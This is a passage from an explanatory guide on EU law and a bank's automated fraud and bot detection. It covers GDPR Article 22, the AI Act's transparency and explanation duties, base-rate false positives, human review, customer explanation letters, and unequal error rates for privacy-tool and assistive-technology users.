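The high-risk duties don't apply to the bot check or the keystroke comparison, but the bans still do. Under the amended Article 4, the bank must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though it need not guarantee a particular level of knowledge. For a fraud analyst, this could mean learning why a privacy browser produces false positives.

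Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the delay to the high-risk deadline did not postpone the transparency duties in Article 50. These duties have little effect on a detector that works in the background, because the duty to tell users they are dealing with AI applies to systems that interact with people directly, such as chatbots. But deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them, so the bank would already have to tell customers if it inferred their stress or age from their typing. Article 50 exempts systems that the law permits for detecting crime, subject to safeguards, but the bank would need a law that permits its particular use.

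The GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive continue to apply alongside the AI Act, so a keystroke comparison that is not high-risk under the Act can still need explicit consent under the GDPR. A high-risk classification also does not make a system lawful, because Annex III covers biometric systems only to the extent that other law permits their use.

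## Acting on a score: blocking, explanation and appeal

A detector can lock an honest customer out of a bank account. Article 22 of the GDPR limits when a bank may leave such a decision to software, whether or not the detector is high-risk under the AI Act.

### When a decision falls under Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from certain automated decisions. It applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, software makes it alone (including by profiling the person), and it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

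There must be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. Under Recital 71, a decision can include a "measure", so freezing an account counts as one.

The decision must also be solely automated. A decision that an analyst reviews later is still solely automated until that review. If software freezes an account at 11 p.m. on Friday and an analyst looks at it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the customer has been subject to a solely automated decision for 58 hours.

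Finally, the effect must be legal or similarly significant. Under the Article 29 Working Party's 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, this depends on such things as how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes someone. The bank's four possible responses differ widely:

| Automatic response | Effect on the customer | Within Article 22? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a code at login | A short delay | No, unless the customer cannot receive the code and has no other way in |
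| Refuse a payment | From a missed cinema ticket to a lost deposit on a flat | Sometimes |
| Freeze the account | No money for rent or food until the bank lifts the freeze | Yes, unless it is very brief |
| Close the account | The contract ends | Yes, as a legal effect |

A refused payment is the hardest case to classify. A customer could argue that every refusal has a legal effect, because payment law normally entitles the customer to have a valid order carried out. The bank could reply that a refusal has no important effect if the customer can reverse it within a minute by entering a code. That reply is reasonable for small payments, but the bank should treat an automatic refusal with no quick remedy as falling under Article 22.

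### When a vendor's score is the decision

A vendor may supply only a score and leave the decision to block to the bank. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a similar division of work. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions.

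The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the agency would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have done so because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

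Suppose a fraud vendor that acts as a controller marks 1,000 accounts as "block" in a month. If the bank freezes 990 of them, the vendor's score has the determining role and the judgment probably applies to the vendor. If the bank examines other evidence and freezes only 300, the vendor has a good argument that its score was one input among several. The Court set no percentage, so cases in between are uncertain. A score that leads only to a request for a code falls outside Article 22 however closely the bank follows it, because the effect is too small. If the vendor is only the bank's processor, the duties under Article 22 fall on the bank either way.

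### Contract, law and explicit consent

The CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the customer does not have to invoke it. One of three exceptions must apply before the bank switches on automatic freezing.

The first covers decisions necessary for a contract with the customer. An instant transfer reaches the recipient within ten seconds, too fast for an analyst to stop a thief, so a brief automatic freeze is plausibly necessary to protect the customer's money. This argument may fail, because the EDPB doubts that fraud profiling is necessary for a contract. It does not work for closing an account, which can usually wait for a member of staff to decide.

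The second exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law. Recital 71 mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service as examples, but a recital cannot authorise anything by itself. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the authorising law must contain safeguards, including the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. Current payment law lets a bank block a card or other payment instrument on suspicion of fraud if the contract provides for it, but does not set out these safeguards for automated decisions. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, explicitly allows automated decisions in checks against money laundering, but requires meaningful human intervention before a bank refuses or ends a customer relationship.

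The third is explicit consent, but a fraudster can refuse it. If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least the same three rights: to obtain human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision.

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for special-category data. An automated decision may be based on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law, and either case requires suitable safeguards. A freeze triggered by the keystroke comparison therefore needs two permissions, one for the automated decision and one for the biometric data. The bank can avoid this problem if it responds to a typing mismatch only by asking the customer for a verification code.

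The Digital Omnibus might loosen these rules. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would remove the main argument against automatic account closures. But the Council's first compromise appears to have dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The bank should plan around the existing prohibition.

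### Why most flagged customers are honest

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly honest people. If a bank handles one million logins and 0.1% are fraudulent, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 fraudulent logins and 9,990 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
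| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged logins, or 8.3%, are fraudulent. In general, if p is the share of logins that are fraudulent, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Better detection would help little, since catching every fraudulent login would raise the share of correct flags only to 9.1%. Halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15.3%, and the bank would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. The problem also occurs in practice. At the company that Kalantari and colleagues studied, only 2% of sessions flagged for a browser mismatch had a known link to an account takeover.

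### What makes human review meaningful

Under the Working Party's guidelines, the bank can avoid Article 22 by having an analyst confirm each block, but only if the analyst has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to fraud detection in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. It argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered the human involvement hardly more than symbolic.

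Reviewing the 10,890 flagged logins at five minutes each would take about 900 hours. If the bank had only a tenth of that time, analysts would have 30 seconds per case and would probably follow the score. The bank should therefore reserve review for the few cases where it wants to freeze or close an account.

High agreement between analysts and the score can mean that analysts uphold flags without really reviewing them, but a very accurate score would also produce it. When only 8% of flags are correct, an analyst who upholds nearly all of them is usually wrong. The bank can test its reviewers by mixing logins of known honest customers into the queue and counting how many the reviewers release. It can also show reviewers the payment history and the customer's reply before the score.

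### How a graded response changes the harm

The harm caused by the same 10,890 flags depends heavily on what the bank does next. Suppose one honest customer in ten fails the code check, perhaps because the phone is lost or has no signal, and one fraudster in five passes it by persuading the victim to read out the code. Suppose also that the 400 highest scores belong to 300 fraudulent and 100 honest logins.

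| Response to flagged logins | Fraudulent logins stopped | Honest logins locked out |
|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 900 | 9,990 |
| Ask for a code in every case | 720 | 999 |
| Block the 400 highest scores and ask for a code in the rest | 780 | 1,089 |

Compared with asking everyone for a code, blocking everyone stops 180 more fraudulent logins and locks out 8,991 more honest ones, or about 50 for each fraud stopped. Blocking only the highest-scoring logins stops 60 more fraudulent logins and locks out 90 more honest ones, or 1.5 for each fraud stopped. That may be acceptable, especially if the bank reaches those 90 people quickly.

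The bank can use measures stricter than asking for a code but milder than freezing the account. For example, it could let the customer see the balance and pay existing bills, but hold any payment to a new recipient for a few hours. An honest customer could still pay the rent, and a thief would gain little beyond seeing the account.

Some customers may struggle to use a code, however. Someone who types with a single switch may need longer than the 30 seconds a code is valid, and someone with poor eyesight may be unable to read it. Since June 2025 the European Accessibility Act has required consumer banking services to offer identification and security methods that people with disabilities can use. The bank therefore needs to offer more than one way to pass the check, such as a spoken code, a passkey or a call with staff, and should allow extra time.

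### What a blocked customer can be told

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to an Article 22 decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the main authority on what this means. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court asked the CJEU how she could check an explanation that seemed to contradict the refusal.

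An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU instead held that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that they can understand which of their data the system used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step satisfies this. The model's complexity does not justify withholding an explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

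Following that suggestion could be a problem for a fraud team, because the explanation could also tell a thief what to change. But a company may not refuse to answer just by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The bank should therefore keep a full explanation for the authority as well as the shorter one for the customer.

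To find the decisive factors, the bank can recalculate the score with one feature at a time set to a normal value. Suppose a blocked login scored 0.91, above the blocking threshold of 0.8. With a matching browser it would have scored 0.55, and with a normal number of login attempts from the same address, 0.62. Both features were decisive, because with only one of them abnormal the bank would have asked for a code instead of blocking the login. If two features are each enough to keep the score above 0.8, changing only one won't bring it below the threshold, so the bank should also test features in pairs.

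A specimen letter could read:

> At 14:10 on 3 December, our fraud detection system automatically blocked a login to your account and stopped outgoing payments because the login appeared to come from a computer program. The decision was based on a mismatch between the browser's technical details and its stated version, and on an unusual number of login attempts from the same internet connection. If we had found only one of these, we would just have asked for a code. We did not use your typing, your income or your past purchases. Privacy software or a shared connection can cause both. If the login was yours, you can call the number on your card. A staff member who can lift the block will hear your explanation and give you a decision within two hours. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

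The letter omits the property counts, the number of attempts and the threshold, the details most useful to an attacker. Naming the browser mismatch helps an attacker less, since a bot maker can discover it by trying different browsers. The bank should send the letter only after confirming the customer's identity through another channel, because the person asking why a login failed may be the thief.

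Other laws affect when a bank must explain its decision and what it can say. When a bank blocks a card or other payment instrument, payment law requires it to tell the customer and give reasons, normally beforehand or immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. Anti-money-laundering law forbids telling customers that the bank has reported them as suspicious. A customer who only had to enter a code has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), but can still ask for a copy of any personal data the bank has kept.

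Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on most high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions a human makes with the system's help. It does not cover the bank's login check, which is not high-risk, but it would matter if the bank used login scores to assess loans and a loan officer made the final choice. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, so the bank should be ready to give these explanations by then.

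### Who is wrongly flagged

A false-positive rate of 1% is an average, so the risk can differ between customers. The 9,990 false alarms could affect 9,990 people once each, or 500 people about 20 times each. Errors tend to cluster on the same customers, because a customer with an unusual browser has the same browser at the next login.

Users of privacy tools are at obvious risk of being blocked, because the warning signs that Martínez Llamas and colleagues list, such as the address of a virtual private network (VPN) or a browser without JavaScript, are also typical of someone trying to avoid tracking. A 2016 study by Khattak and co-workers found that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked or restricted visitors who used the anonymity network Tor. Some Tor traffic was surely malicious, so the figure measures unequal treatment, not false positives.

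People who share an IP address can be penalised for other users' behaviour. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that addresses shared by many subscribers were rate-limited about three times as often as others, although bots were no more common on them. Providers put the most subscribers on each address where addresses are scarce, so the problem affects some countries much more than others.

The evidence on old devices is indirect. A phone that no longer receives updates has a browser version that few others use, and a version table based on recent logins may not include it. *How Unique is Whose Web Browser?* (Berke, Bacis and colleagues, 2024) reports a greater fingerprinting risk for older and poorer Americans. This is a good reason to test for unequal errors, but it does not prove that such errors exist, because the study did not measure how often detectors flag people by mistake.

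Assistive technology can resemble automation. A screen reader can activate a button without mouse movement, dictation software can insert a whole word at once, and an eye tracker can make the cursor jump. The effect of a motor impairment is harder to predict. A tremor makes a mouse path less straight, so a check for straight lines might flag it less often, but software that steadies the cursor could lead to more flags. Symptoms that vary from day to day could also stop a customer's typing from matching their own profile.

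The largest gap in the evidence discussed here is the lack of measured error rates for these customers. The 3.16% false-positive rate for the browser rules of Venugopalan and colleagues came from students, as did the human movements in the *FP-Agent* experiment. Such samples cannot show how a detector treats a 75-year-old with Parkinson's disease, so the bank should not assume that its average error rate applies to this customer.

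None of the ten signals should be enough to freeze an account by itself. The webdriver flag, the property counts, a comparison of the User-Agent string with the TLS handshake, and the number of attempts per IP address can each justify asking for a verification code, and several of them together can justify a brief freeze. An unfamiliar canvas hash or font list should lead at most to a code, because the customer may have bought a new laptop. The mouse path, keystroke timings and motion-sensor readings should also lead at most to a code, because they depend most on how a customer's body moves.

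### What happens when the bank removes a feature

Removing a feature protects privacy, but it can make errors rarer for some users and more common for others. Suppose the bank has switched on its reserve mouse check, and 2,000 of 100,000 honest logins come from people who use only a keyboard. The detector wrongly flags 6% of these logins and 0.9% of the rest, a total of 1,002. The bank then removes the mouse check and lowers its threshold to catch as many bots as before. The error rate falls to 1.5% for keyboard users but rises to 1.2% for everyone else, which increases the total to 1,206.

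Removing a feature that clears people of suspicion can lead to more checks on legitimate customers. If a customer always uses a VPN, their IP address looks suspicious, but the bank can recognise their usual laptop by its canvas hash. Without device recognition, the customer has to enter a code every time. This is acceptable if the customer has refused consent to device recognition and the code is easy to use, but the bank should count the extra step as a drawback of the added privacy.

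To test the effect of removing a feature, the bank can score the same logins with and without it, adjust the thresholds so that both versions catch the same share of attacks, and compare false positives in each group. It should also look at the logins whose outcome changes, because the two versions can have similar false-positive totals but wrongly flag different customers.

The bank's own records are a poor basis for this test because a customer who cannot pass the check may give up and never be recorded as a false positive. The groups with the worst problems may therefore appear to have the fewest false positives. The bank should invite people who use screen readers, switch controls, old phones and privacy browsers to log in with their own equipment. It can often record the equipment without asking about a diagnosis, which avoids collecting health data.

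Small groups limit what such a test can show. If n volunteers each log in once and none triggers a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n. For 100 volunteers that is 3%, three times the bank's limit. The bank would need about 300 volunteers, with no false alarms, to rule out a rate above 1%. Repeated logins by the same person are not a substitute for more volunteers, because they tend to produce the same error.

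Successful appeals can also reveal problems with a feature. If staff lift 60% of blocks on users of one privacy browser and 20% of other blocks, the bank should examine the feature behind the browser users' blocks before the next planned review. The bank can also let customers choose a code instead of the mouse check in their ordinary account settings, so that nobody has to disclose an illness to log in.
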